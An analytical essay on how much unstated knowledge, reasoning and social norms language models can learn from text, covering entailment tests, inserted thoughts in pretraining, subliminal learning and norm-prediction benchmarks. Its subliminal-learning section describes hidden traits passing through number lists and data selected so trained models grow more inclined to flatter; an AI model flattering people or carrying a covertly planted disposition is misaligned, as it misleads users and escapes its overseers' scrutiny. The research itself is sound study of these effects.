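The argument starts with an artificially simple speaker who picks sentences at random from those she believes. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that she says *x* and then *y*. If *x* entails *y*, she believes *y* whenever she believes *x*, so after saying *x* she is as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. If *x* does not entail *y*, she sometimes believes *x* without believing *y*, so she is less likely to say *y* than to repeat *x*. Therefore *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

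Real people do not talk like this, so the main proof uses a speaker who follows Grice's maxims. She weighs how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it, and never gains anything by telling the listener what he already knows. For her, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares the probability of adding *y* with the probability of stopping. On the right, she has just said *y*, so saying it again would tell the listener nothing. If adding *y* after *x* is equally unattractive, then *y* tells him nothing there either, and *x* must already have implied it. (A later correction adds an exception: the two sides can also match when *y* almost contradicts *x*.)

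The test is hard to apply in practice because most sentences are very rare. By the paper's estimate, applying it to four-word sentences by counting alone would take a corpus of about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. A language model could in principle do better than counting because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen confirmed this on an artificial language with seven possible utterances, where even a very simple model separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than counts did. They doubted that the language models of the time could do this for ordinary English.

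Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used collections of English sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailed or not. The models' probabilities distinguished the two kinds of pair well above chance, and better language models generally did so more accurately, but the pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicts. According to the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely addition, yet in these collections the models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities.

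The reversal appears to be real. It remained when the researchers left out contradictory pairs, which might have distorted the comparison. When they fitted weights for the four probabilities in the test statistically, the weights overall had the same signs as in the reversed version. But sentences that differ in "and" and "or" followed the original theory instead, as did most of those that differ in numbers.

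To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundancy in books, news, reviews and other writing. They took runs of six sentences and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. This was true of 0.24% of the runs from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a collection of news articles. They estimated that a writer who always avoided redundancy would write an entailed sentence at most about 0.005% of the time.

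People repeat themselves for emphasis, like the restaurant reviewer who complained of finding a lemon in his beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." They also summarize and explain. Adjusting the theory for repetition did not account for the reversal. Adjusting it for explanations might, because a writer who has given reasons is quite likely to state the conclusion that follows from them. This account is incomplete because it does not cover why "and" and "or" behave differently. The models may also misjudge some of the probabilities.

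Together, the two papers are good evidence that text contains information about what follows from what, and that models learn some of it by predicting words. But inferring *Z* from *X* requires knowing how *Z* affects what people write, and a plausible theory of this was wrong in most of the cases tested. Someone who trusted the theory would have drawn the opposite of the correct conclusion from the evidence. The researchers found the mistake because they had human labels, which a corpus does not normally include.

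### Putting the reasoning back

Writers also leave out reasoning that led to what they wrote. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats web text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. It suggests that people learn efficiently from a research paper because they work out the missing steps as they read. The paper therefore tests adding plausible missing steps to a model's training text.

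The researchers started with TinyLlama, a small pretrained language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further by text prediction on 480 million word-pieces of mathematical web pages. Before each passage they inserted a "thought" containing background knowledge and reasoning that could have led the author to write it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote these thoughts after seeing both the passage and the text before it. The researchers trained every version of the model for the same total of 8 billion word-pieces. They then tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

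| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion word-pieces of similar pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the original pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Sixteen times as much real text helped the small model less than the thoughts did. At first sight, this suggests that the pages contained a lot of unstated reasoning that the small model could not work out on its own.

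However, the help came from a much stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. It had learned a lot of mathematics that was not in these pages and had also been through further training, so some of what it inserted may have come from its training rather than from the pages. Its ability to fill in missing steps therefore does not show that the pages contained them.

The reasoning paraphrases are a partial control, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote those, and slightly more of them than thoughts. The small model still scored six points higher with the thoughts. Keeping each thought beside the passage it explained also mattered, since the MATH score fell to 22.4% when the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages. So the gain did not come only from exposing the small model to GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, but these results do not show how much of the reasoning was already in the pages.

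### Learning without a stronger teacher

Ruan and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to answering this. They used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for only 240 million word-pieces, to teach TinyLlama what a thought should look like. TinyLlama then wrote its own thoughts for a separate 1.92 billion word-pieces. For each passage it produced four candidates, and the procedure chose among them at random, with probabilities in proportion to

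*w* = *p*(*Z*, *X*) / *q*(*Z* | *X*)

*p*(*Z*, *X*) is the probability the model gives to the thought and the passage together, and *q*(*Z* | *X*) is the probability that it writes that thought after seeing the passage. The formula favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easier to predict, and penalises those the model was likely to write anyway. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the passages with the chosen thoughts, used this copy to write better thoughts, and repeated the process.

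MATH scores improved over three rounds. After extra training on the test's own practice problems, they were still improving in the fourth round. The models beat versions trained on the raw pages, including one with the same total training. Choosing from more candidates also improved results. Since no stronger model wrote the later thoughts, those gains must have come largely from the pages and from what TinyLlama already knew.

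The experiment still began with the stronger model's examples, which may have taught TinyLlama some mathematics as well as a format. Scores on GSM8K also fell over successive rounds unless the model first had practice problems, though they stayed above those of models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

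*RLP* (2025) describes a method for training a model to write a short thought before it predicts the next word-piece. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the piece that really came next, compared with predicting it without a thought. For example, if a cook remarks that the ham is salty, the thought "so she will add less salt" would earn a reward if the recipe then used less salt. Because the reward is calculated from the text, nobody has to mark the thought as right or wrong. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, similarly reward a model for reasoning to the correct next piece, and report that it predicts text more accurately as a result.

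Researchers have also tested this outside mathematics. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on general web pages and tested how well they predicted other web pages. A model trained on pages with inserted thoughts did as well as they would expect from an ordinary model with 1.80 times as much real text. The figure for paraphrases was 1.48, but joining the paraphrases of each page into one long document raised it to 1.64. Some of the benefit of thoughts may therefore come from making documents longer, which lets the model train for more steps before it starts to memorise.

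An outside model with 8 billion parameters wrote these thoughts, so the student may again have improved because its teacher was more capable. Kim and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation, because a student five times larger gained even more from the same thoughts. This is some reassurance, but the larger student was still much smaller than the teacher.

The use of stronger teachers seems to be growing. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports gains from generated thoughts on up to 100 billion word-pieces. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong, fully trained model both to insert reasoning into training text and to judge what the new model writes. This may well produce better models, but they are worse evidence about human writing because they absorb some of the teacher's further training.

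Because these thoughts are all in words, they can supply reasoning that an author left unstated, but not knowledge that nobody can put into words. They also don't have to match what the author was thinking. A thought succeeds if it makes the passage more predictable, and a tidy derivation may do this better than the confused reasoning that led the author to her result. Mathematics is a favourable subject because logic often determines which step is missing, regardless of who wrote the page.

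### What the text does not determine

Some causes leave no trace in a text, and then no reader can recover them from it. Information theory puts this as

*H*(*Z* | *X*) = *H*(*Z*) − *I*(*Z*; *X*)

*H*(*Z*) is the reader's uncertainty about the cause before reading, measured in bits. *I*(*Z*; *X*) is how much reading the text reduces that uncertainty on average, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

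Suppose cooks season soup in one of four equally common ways. They add the salt early or late, and they taste the soup hot or let the spoonful cool. Their recipes show when the salt goes in, but nothing in them mentions or depends on how the cook tastes the soup. The four practices are equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is 2 bits. Knowing when the salt goes in removes 1 bit of uncertainty and leaves 1 bit. A reader can be certain that a cook adds salt late and still have only an even chance of guessing how she tastes the soup. More recipes of the same kind or a larger model would not improve those odds.

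Further reasoning about the text would not help either, because nothing a model works out from *X* alone, including thoughts it writes for itself, can contain more information about *Z* than *X* does. TinyLlama could improve by writing its own thoughts only because it had not yet extracted all the information in the pages and its earlier training, which is presumably always true of real models.

The limit applies only to a particular body of text. If one cook explains on a forum why she lets the spoonful cool, her post becomes part of *X*, and the two ways of tasting can then be told apart.

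The reader's purpose also matters. If two cooks would always write the same recipes, someone who only wants recipes can use either cook, but someone who eats their soup may notice a difference. When people exercise a skill entirely in writing, a model that has to do the same job doesn't need to learn differences between them that never affect the writing.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove a more hopeful result. Even if speakers do not follow Grice's maxims, an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning, provided that for every two candidate meanings, some text is more likely under one than the other. They expect this condition to hold because they consider it uncontroversial that what people mean affects what they say. The proof does not provide a way to extract these relations from the probabilities, and a usable method may not exist. The condition is also much less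 certain for know-how, since a cook could change how she holds the spoon without changing a word of her recipe.

### Clues too rare to notice

Text may distinguish two practices and still give a model little reason to learn the difference. Suppose a clue matters at only one word-piece in a million, where a model gives the correct piece a probability of 50% if it understands the clue and 1% if it doesn't. Understanding the clue reduces the loss on that piece by log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, but reduces the average loss by only 0.0000056 bits per piece. The small models that Kim and colleagues trained on real text alone had an average loss of about 5 bits per piece, so the improvement would be roughly a millionth of that.

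Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen point out that their test may fail even when a model's average loss is low. The test depends on how likely people are to say the same sentence twice in a row. People seldom do this, so a model can get these probabilities badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

Even a rare clue can appear many times in a large corpus. In a trillion word-pieces, a one-in-a-million clue appears a million times, and training adjusts the model a little each time. Larger models have more room for such details once they have learned the common patterns. This might partly explain why the largest version of GPT-3 knew the colour of a banana when the smaller ones did not. Because such clues are rare, average loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a particular piece of know-how, so that has to be tested specifically.

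### A fondness for cats in lists of numbers

An experiment on language models provides striking evidence that text can carry something its author never stated. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often becomes more likely to name the cat.

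A human reader would find nothing about cats in the numbers. But the model that generated them had a preference for cats, which slightly changed the numbers it produced. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model trained on such numbers picks up the preference mostly from a small set of places where teachers with different preferences would have produced different numbers. When they excluded those places from the training, the effect mostly disappeared.

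Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same internal numbers. When they do, an adjustment that makes the student's output more like the teacher's also tends to make the student resemble the teacher in other ways. The researchers did not find the effect between models that started with different numbers.

More recent work by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) complicates this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they trained thousands of student models on lists of numbers and found some transfer between models of every kind they compared. The table shows results mainly for Pythia, a family of small research models. The second column gives the share of students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student trained on neutral lists. The third gives the typical increase in that probability among only those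 students.

| Teacher and student | Students above all neutral ones | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually very weak. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after such long training on numbers that the students' language had deteriorated. (In another version of the experiment, where students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, unrelated models did about as well as related ones. Human authors do not publish their probabilities.)

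Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers mattered. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had appeared first in the teacher's answers. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Some of the disposition was therefore present in the frequencies alone, which anyone could count without learning that they had anything to do with an animal.

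The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the standard instructions placed before each conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when they were missing, compared with 9% before any training. Nief and colleagues regard the whole effect as an artifact of a particular shortcut for training models, because it disappeared when they trained all of a model's internal numbers. This conclusion now looks too strong, since Tang and colleagues obtained the effect by training a whole Pythia model.

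Subliminal learning shows that a text can pass an unstated disposition to a model trained on it, but not that human writing does this to language models. When a student model is trained on numbers generated by a teacher with the same starting point, the adjustment that makes it produce similar numbers also gives it the teacher's preference for cats. A person and a language model share no such starting point. Training on a cook's recipes will make a model more likely to write similar recipes, but this gives no reason to expect it to acquire her other habits, unless those habits affect her writing in ways that a model so different from her can use.

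Ordinary language seems to transfer behavioral tendencies between different kinds of models better than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* to an existing collection of 740,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A model scored each pair by how much an instruction to behave in a certain way, such as flattering people, increased its preference for the marked answer. The researchers used these scores to select 25,000 pairs. Other models trained on this selection became more inclined to flatter than those trained on a random selection, even when they were unlike the model that did the scoring.

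A model still chose those pairs to transmit a trait, which no human author does. A closer test might have a panel taste soup from several cooks, then check whether models trained on the good cooks' e-mails about train times gave better advice about salt than models trained on the other cooks' e-mails. It would be surprising if they did. The cooks' recipes would be a much better place to look, because skill at cooking is more likely to affect what a cook writes about food.

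## Unstated social and moral norms in ordinary writing

Most people follow many social norms, the standards that members of a group expect one another to follow, but could state only a few. These norms should still be easier to learn from text than a skill such as seasoning food, because they affect nearly everything a person writes. When a cook e-mails a friend about train times, for example, she may apologise for keeping the friend waiting, but her way of seasoning affects little of what she writes except her recipes.

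### Moral habit as a native language

In his 1948 essay "The Tower of Babel", Oakeshott contrasted two forms of moral life. In the first, people act from habits they picked up as children by living with others who behaved that way. They learned their native language in the same way, and nobody can say when the learning began. In the second, people consciously apply moral rules or pursue ideals they can state and defend. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*, explains that Oakeshott expected every society to have some of both but wanted habit to predominate. Habits keep changing, as languages do, while people who think they have found the right ideal are reluctant to change it. They may also pursue it at the expense of other ideals, as when "in our eagerness to realize justice we come to forget charity".

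On this account, a moral code is another abridgment. *Rationalism in D&D (II)* (2013), a blog post about role-playing games, quotes Oakeshott as saying that reflection gives "verbal expression" to principles that people already follow. Oakeshott still used the comparison with language in his 1975 book *On Human Conduct*, where he wrote that understanding a practice is not a matter of knowing the rules "but of knowing how to speak it" (quoted in *Ryle & Oakeshott on the "Knowing-How/Knowing-That" Distinction*, 2009).

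This comparison can support either side of the argument about text. Base models learn grammar from sentences that use it, so if people learn morals the way they learn grammar, perhaps a model can also learn morals from use. But Oakeshott's child lives with people who scold her, laugh at her and forgive her, and she wants them to like her. Text also differs in how it presents grammar and manners, since every grammatical sentence is an example of grammar in use, but an account of a dinner party only describes the guests' manners.

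That objection is right about conduct that needs no words, such as how close to stand to a stranger. But when someone writes a letter to apologise, turn down an invitation or console a widow, the letter records the conduct itself. The corpus also contains many explicit moral rules and ideals, Oakeshott's second form of moral life, in sermons, codes of conduct and manifestos. A model's condemnation of cruelty may simply reflect explicit statements that cruelty is wrong, so norms that hardly anyone states are a better test.

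Laursen also repeats an old criticism by Neal Wood, who asked how a tradition can serve as a standard if it is always changing, and how anyone can tell what belongs to it. A corpus has a similar problem because it mixes the habits of many countries and decades, and what was polite in one may be rude in another. A model that learned only the average of these habits would not match the manners of any particular group. To do better, it has to infer who is writing, as Karvonen's chess model estimated the players' skill.

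### How usage shows what people expect

Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any action can count as following a given rule if the rule is suitably interpreted. He concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it. Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He held that norms are implicit in practice before anyone formulates them, because people already treat some actions as correct and others as mistakes. In one of his examples, members of a community share a norm, even if they have no word for "ought", because they beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing the right kind of leaf.

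Brandom denied that a norm is just a regularity in behaviour. If it were, most people could never be in the wrong. In a kitchen where the cooks usually forget to wipe the counter, wiping it may still be the norm, and their apologies when someone complains are evidence of it. A reader who only counted how often the cooks wiped the counter would miss this. But people also write about how they and others react, and even a short remark can reveal a norm.

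| What someone writes | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| "Sorry I'm late, the bus broke down." | People should be on time, and a breakdown is an acceptable excuse |
| "He even did the washing-up." | Nobody expected him to |
| "She asked for salt, but the cook didn't seem to mind." | Asking for salt might offend a cook |
| A joke about a guest who salts his soup before tasting it | Guests should taste the food first |
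| A novel whose dinner guests wait for the hostess to start, without comment | Waiting is normal in that household |

Reporting bias may even help reveal norms, because breaking a norm is one thing that makes an event worth writing about. Gordon and Van Durme counted many mentions of being late. Those mentions are a poor guide to how often people are late, but they suggest that people mind lateness.

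Norms that nobody breaks may leave little trace in writing. If no text objects to guests washing their hands in the soup, this could be because people find it acceptable or because nobody does it. In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel exposed such unstated norms by having his students break them. Some students behaved like lodgers in their own homes, and their bewildered families demanded explanations. Comic novels and stories about foreigners or small children also show norms being broken, so a norm that adults never break in life may still appear in writing. Some norms probably do not appear even there, and a reader could learn those only by analogy with others.

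### Flowers, insects and names

*Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) was the first paper to show clearly that a program can pick up unstated attitudes from ordinary text. It adapts a test in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. People are usually faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed. The researchers replaced people's reaction times with a word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.

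For each flower or insect word *w*, they calculated

*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) − average of cos(*w*, *b*)

where *a* stands for each of the pleasant words in turn and *b* for each of the unpleasant ones. The cosine, cos, measures how similar two words' lists of numbers are. It is close to 1 for words that occur in very similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words. The size of the effect is

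*d* = (average *s* for flowers − average *s* for insects) / standard deviation of *s* over all the flowers and insects

Here is an invented example with two flowers and two insects.

| Word | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| daisy | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

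The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.155, so *d* is about 1.6.

With the real embedding, *d* was 1.50 for flowers versus insects. It was 1.41 for names common among white Americans versus names common among black Americans, with the white names closer to the pleasant words. How strongly an occupation's name leaned towards female words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in that occupation.

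Few people write that wasps are unpleasant, and even fewer write that a first name is unpleasant, so the embedding must have derived most of these associations from which words appear together. The three results concern a harmless taste, a racial prejudice and a fact about employment, but the method expresses all of them as the same kind of number. An embedding that places "nurse" near "she" does not show whether writers think nurses ought to be women or merely that most of them are. In Brandom's terms, it records regularities in how people use words, but not whether they treat anything as correct.

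In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used embeddings trained on text from successive decades of the twentieth century. They found that changes in the associations between words tracked changes in American society, including the share of women in different occupations. Old text therefore preserves some of the attitudes of its time, although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

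### From associations to conduct

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) argued that nobody could write down all of a society's values for a machine, but that its stories contain many of them tacitly. They had people write short, simple stories about an ordinary errand, such as collecting medicine from a pharmacy. A program worked out from the stories which events usually happen and in what order, then rewarded a simulated customer for behaving like the characters. A customer rewarded only for getting the medicine quickly might steal it, whereas one rewarded for following the stories would wait and pay.

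This is a good idea, but the writers were commissioned to describe a typical trip to the pharmacy, much as Kamath and colleagues' workers mentioned absent objects when asked to. Published stories rarely describe such routine errands. They are mostly about things going wrong, and their heroes steal, lie and crash cars more than most readers do. A program that copied what characters usually do could learn from a thriller that this behavior is normal. It would also need to learn from how other characters react, which was much harder for programs in 2016 than it is now.

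In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-Like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do* (2022), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues entered phrases describing actions into the language model BERT. A single direction in the model's internal numbers largely separated actions that people approve of from those they condemn. A new phrase's position along this direction agreed fairly well with people's ratings, although nobody had trained the model to rate actions. An earlier system from the same group also classed killing people as wrong and killing time as fine.

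These results are now mainly of historical interest. They were also weak evidence about unstated norms, since many sentences state that killing is wrong. Studies of small everyday matters, such as whether one may eat on a bus, provide better evidence because people seldom write down the rules for them.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in a restroom. In 2023, 555 people in the United States had each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in some of these scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked four chat models to estimate the average American rating for each scenario. They asked each question five times and averaged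 the answers.

| Model | Variance explained (*R*²) | Average error, in points | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, as people had to do, the models still beat 96.0% to 99.6% of the participants.

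The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the models predicted the average while the people gave their own opinions. If half of a group rates dancing in the park at 9 and the other half at 7, a model that answers 8 matches the average exactly and beats every member of the group, though all of them may know that the average is 8. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mainly a report of what society expects, so each person was in effect estimating the same thing as the models. This is partly true, but someone who dislikes dogs may well give a lower rating to bringing one to a bar. Strimling and colleagues suggest that a future study should ask people to predict the average too.

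The *R*² figures do not depend on this comparison and are the better evidence. The models predicted fairly accurately, but not perfectly, which behaviours Americans find more and less appropriate. With 40 ratings per scenario, the human averages are uncertain by about 0.3 points, so even a perfect predictor would have an average error of roughly a quarter of a point. GPT-4.5's error was more than twice that.

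The design of the scenarios helps address the worry about norms that leave no trace in writing. The researchers paired every behaviour with every situation, which produced many combinations that few people can have written about. The models' overall accuracy suggests that they can combine information about jigsaw puzzles with information about restrooms. This evidence is not conclusive, because the study does not compare common combinations with rare ones. The design also extends a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, so the models may have been trained on text about similar ratings.

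Some of the errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, but people rated it 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. It overrated kissing at the movies (7.41, against people's 4.57) and underrated mumbling there (1.27, against 4.00). The three newer models also made both errors about the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show kissing in cinemas too often and rarely mention the people sitting behind, which would be another case of reporting bias. They also point out that "mumble" is usually a criticism, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk at the movies.

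The four models' errors were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60. The paper suggests that this may reflect a limit on what anyone can learn from patterns in text, but that conclusion seems premature. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and they all faced the same ambiguities in the questions, which could explain the correlation. They also didn't share every large error. On the question about waving to a friend in one's own room, GPT-4.5 made its worst error, 4.70 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed by only 0.13.

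A more serious problem is the paper's claim that the models learned all this from language "through statistical learning alone." The study tested only commercial chat models. Some of their knowledge of American manners may have come from further training, because people tend to prefer replies that show a sense of what is appropriate. Testing base models would help separate the two sources.

Predicting a rating is also different from behaving well, since people can be rude on purpose. Someone rating a scenario only has to judge what has already been described, but someone in a conversation has to notice that a norm applies and then find words that satisfy it.

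### Taarof

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) comes closer to this. The benchmark tests language models on taarof, an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean literally what they say. When a taxi driver tells a passenger after a ride, "Be my guest this time," the passenger should insist on paying. An employee whose boss offers her coffee should decline at first. But a chief executive should accept the traditional tea an employee hands round after a meeting, because refusing might seem disrespectful. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Persian speakers learn taarof through years of immersion and social feedback, not formal instruction.

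The benchmark has 450 role-play scenarios. Each one describes a setting and two roles, gives the first speaker's words or situation, and has the model reply. Taarof is expected in 70% of them and out of place in the rest. The researchers based the expected behaviour on 15 academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed it. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. For comparison, three groups of eleven people answered 30 of the scenarios.

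| Who replied, in English scenarios | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| People who are not Iranian | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were polite, but often not in the way taarof requires. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, a small open model, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies were right where taarof was expected. The models typically accepted offers with thanks or made requests directly. They did best with gifts, perhaps because several other cultures also expect people to refuse a gift at first.

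When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 33 and 25 percentage points. The norm was the same, so these models must have known far more about taarof than their English replies showed. GPT-4 may also have been more lenient with replies full of Persian courtesies. The result fits Oakeshott's comparison unusually well, because the models' command of the manners seems to have come with the language. Developers probably do much more of their further training in English than in Persian, so a skill that appears mainly in Persian is more likely to have come from the corpus.

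Persian text alone was not enough, however. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text, scored 40.7% in English, slightly below Llama 3, and gained only 11 points in Persian. Training aimed at taarof helped more. The researchers trained Llama 3 on labelled replies to some of the scenarios and tested it on others, and report improvements of 21.8% from good examples alone and 42.3% from pairs of good and bad replies. A few hundred examples could thus supply or bring out much of what was missing, so a chatbot's good manners are poor evidence of what its original corpus contained.

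The human results suggest that the written expectations are also incomplete. Native speakers departed from them in nearly a fifth of the scenarios where taarof was expected. Some may have made mistakes, but they may also know exceptions that the sources left out, just as the chief executive with the tea is an exception to the rule about refusing. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difference between English and Persian is more likely to stay relevant.

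### Models that have read only old text

A model trained only on old writing is a cleaner test of what text contains because, if its makers kept newer text out, it cannot have learned from chatbots' output or modern surveys of manners. Researchers have recently built several such models. The largest tested so far is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion word-pieces of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

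Its makers also trained one version further to hold a conversation, which could reintroduce modern attitudes. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in their own model, TypewriterLM, by restricting the answers used in its further training to vocabulary from historical documents. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion word-pieces. The restriction keeps out modern words, but the answers can still express modern opinions in older vocabulary.

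Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked the conversational version of Talkie to complete sentences based on old opinion polls. It described spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. A modern chatbot would be very unlikely to say either, so these views presumably came from the corpus. But they are poor examples of unstated norms, since plenty of people stated such opinions in print before 1930.

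The researchers had 121 people talk with Talkie, and many of them asked about the rights of women and minorities. They often pointed out that the model endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups in ways that contradicted it. A historian could say the same of many writers of the period. Oakeshott described two forms of moral life, the professed ideal and the habit of judgment, and the model seems to have learned both from the text, along with the conflict between them. This is only an impression from the transcripts, which the researchers used as background. Their main result was that participants came away with a lower opinion of how much people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty.

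*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, avoiding famous ones that modern models might have memorised. Some questions ask for missing sentences or facts. Others ask for a short passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, or for a line of dialogue that suits a character, which takes some sense of matters such as how young people spoke to their parents. Each question comes with three to seven wrong answers. In one version of the test, the researchers checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They ran this version on Talkie and on a model of the same design trained on modern web text.

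| Model | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie, after further training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Same design, modern web text, base model | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

This comparison comes closest to answering the objection about further training. Talkie did best as a base model, so whatever it had learned about the period came from the old text. But the scores are modest. Guessing would get between about an eighth and a quarter of the questions right, and the score for passages and dialogue was 24.9%. Underwood and colleagues also warn that style strongly influences these probabilities. Talkie may have given an authentic line of dialogue a higher probability because it sounded old, rather than because a daughter would have said it to her father.

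When the models had to write their own answers, the ranking changed. On a scale where authentic period answers average 90, Talkie's conversational version scored 32.9 for passages and dialogue, GPT-4o 26.0, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and GPT-5.6 71.7. The leading models are far more capable in general than Talkie, and their training data presumably includes a great deal of old text. Their results show that models can imitate the period fairly well, but not how much of that ability comes from the writing of the time and how much from what historians and novelists have since written about it.

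The models' mistakes suggest that later writing has some influence on them. Underwood and colleagues found that the leading models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have done so, and their women are too pious. Oakeshott compared an abridgment to a caricature, which fairly describes what the models produced. Reporting bias could explain this, since people who write about the Victorians today dwell on what now seems strange and rarely mention the many ways Victorians behaved like everyone else. Text that the Victorians wrote for each other has the opposite bias, because it leaves out what they all took for granted.

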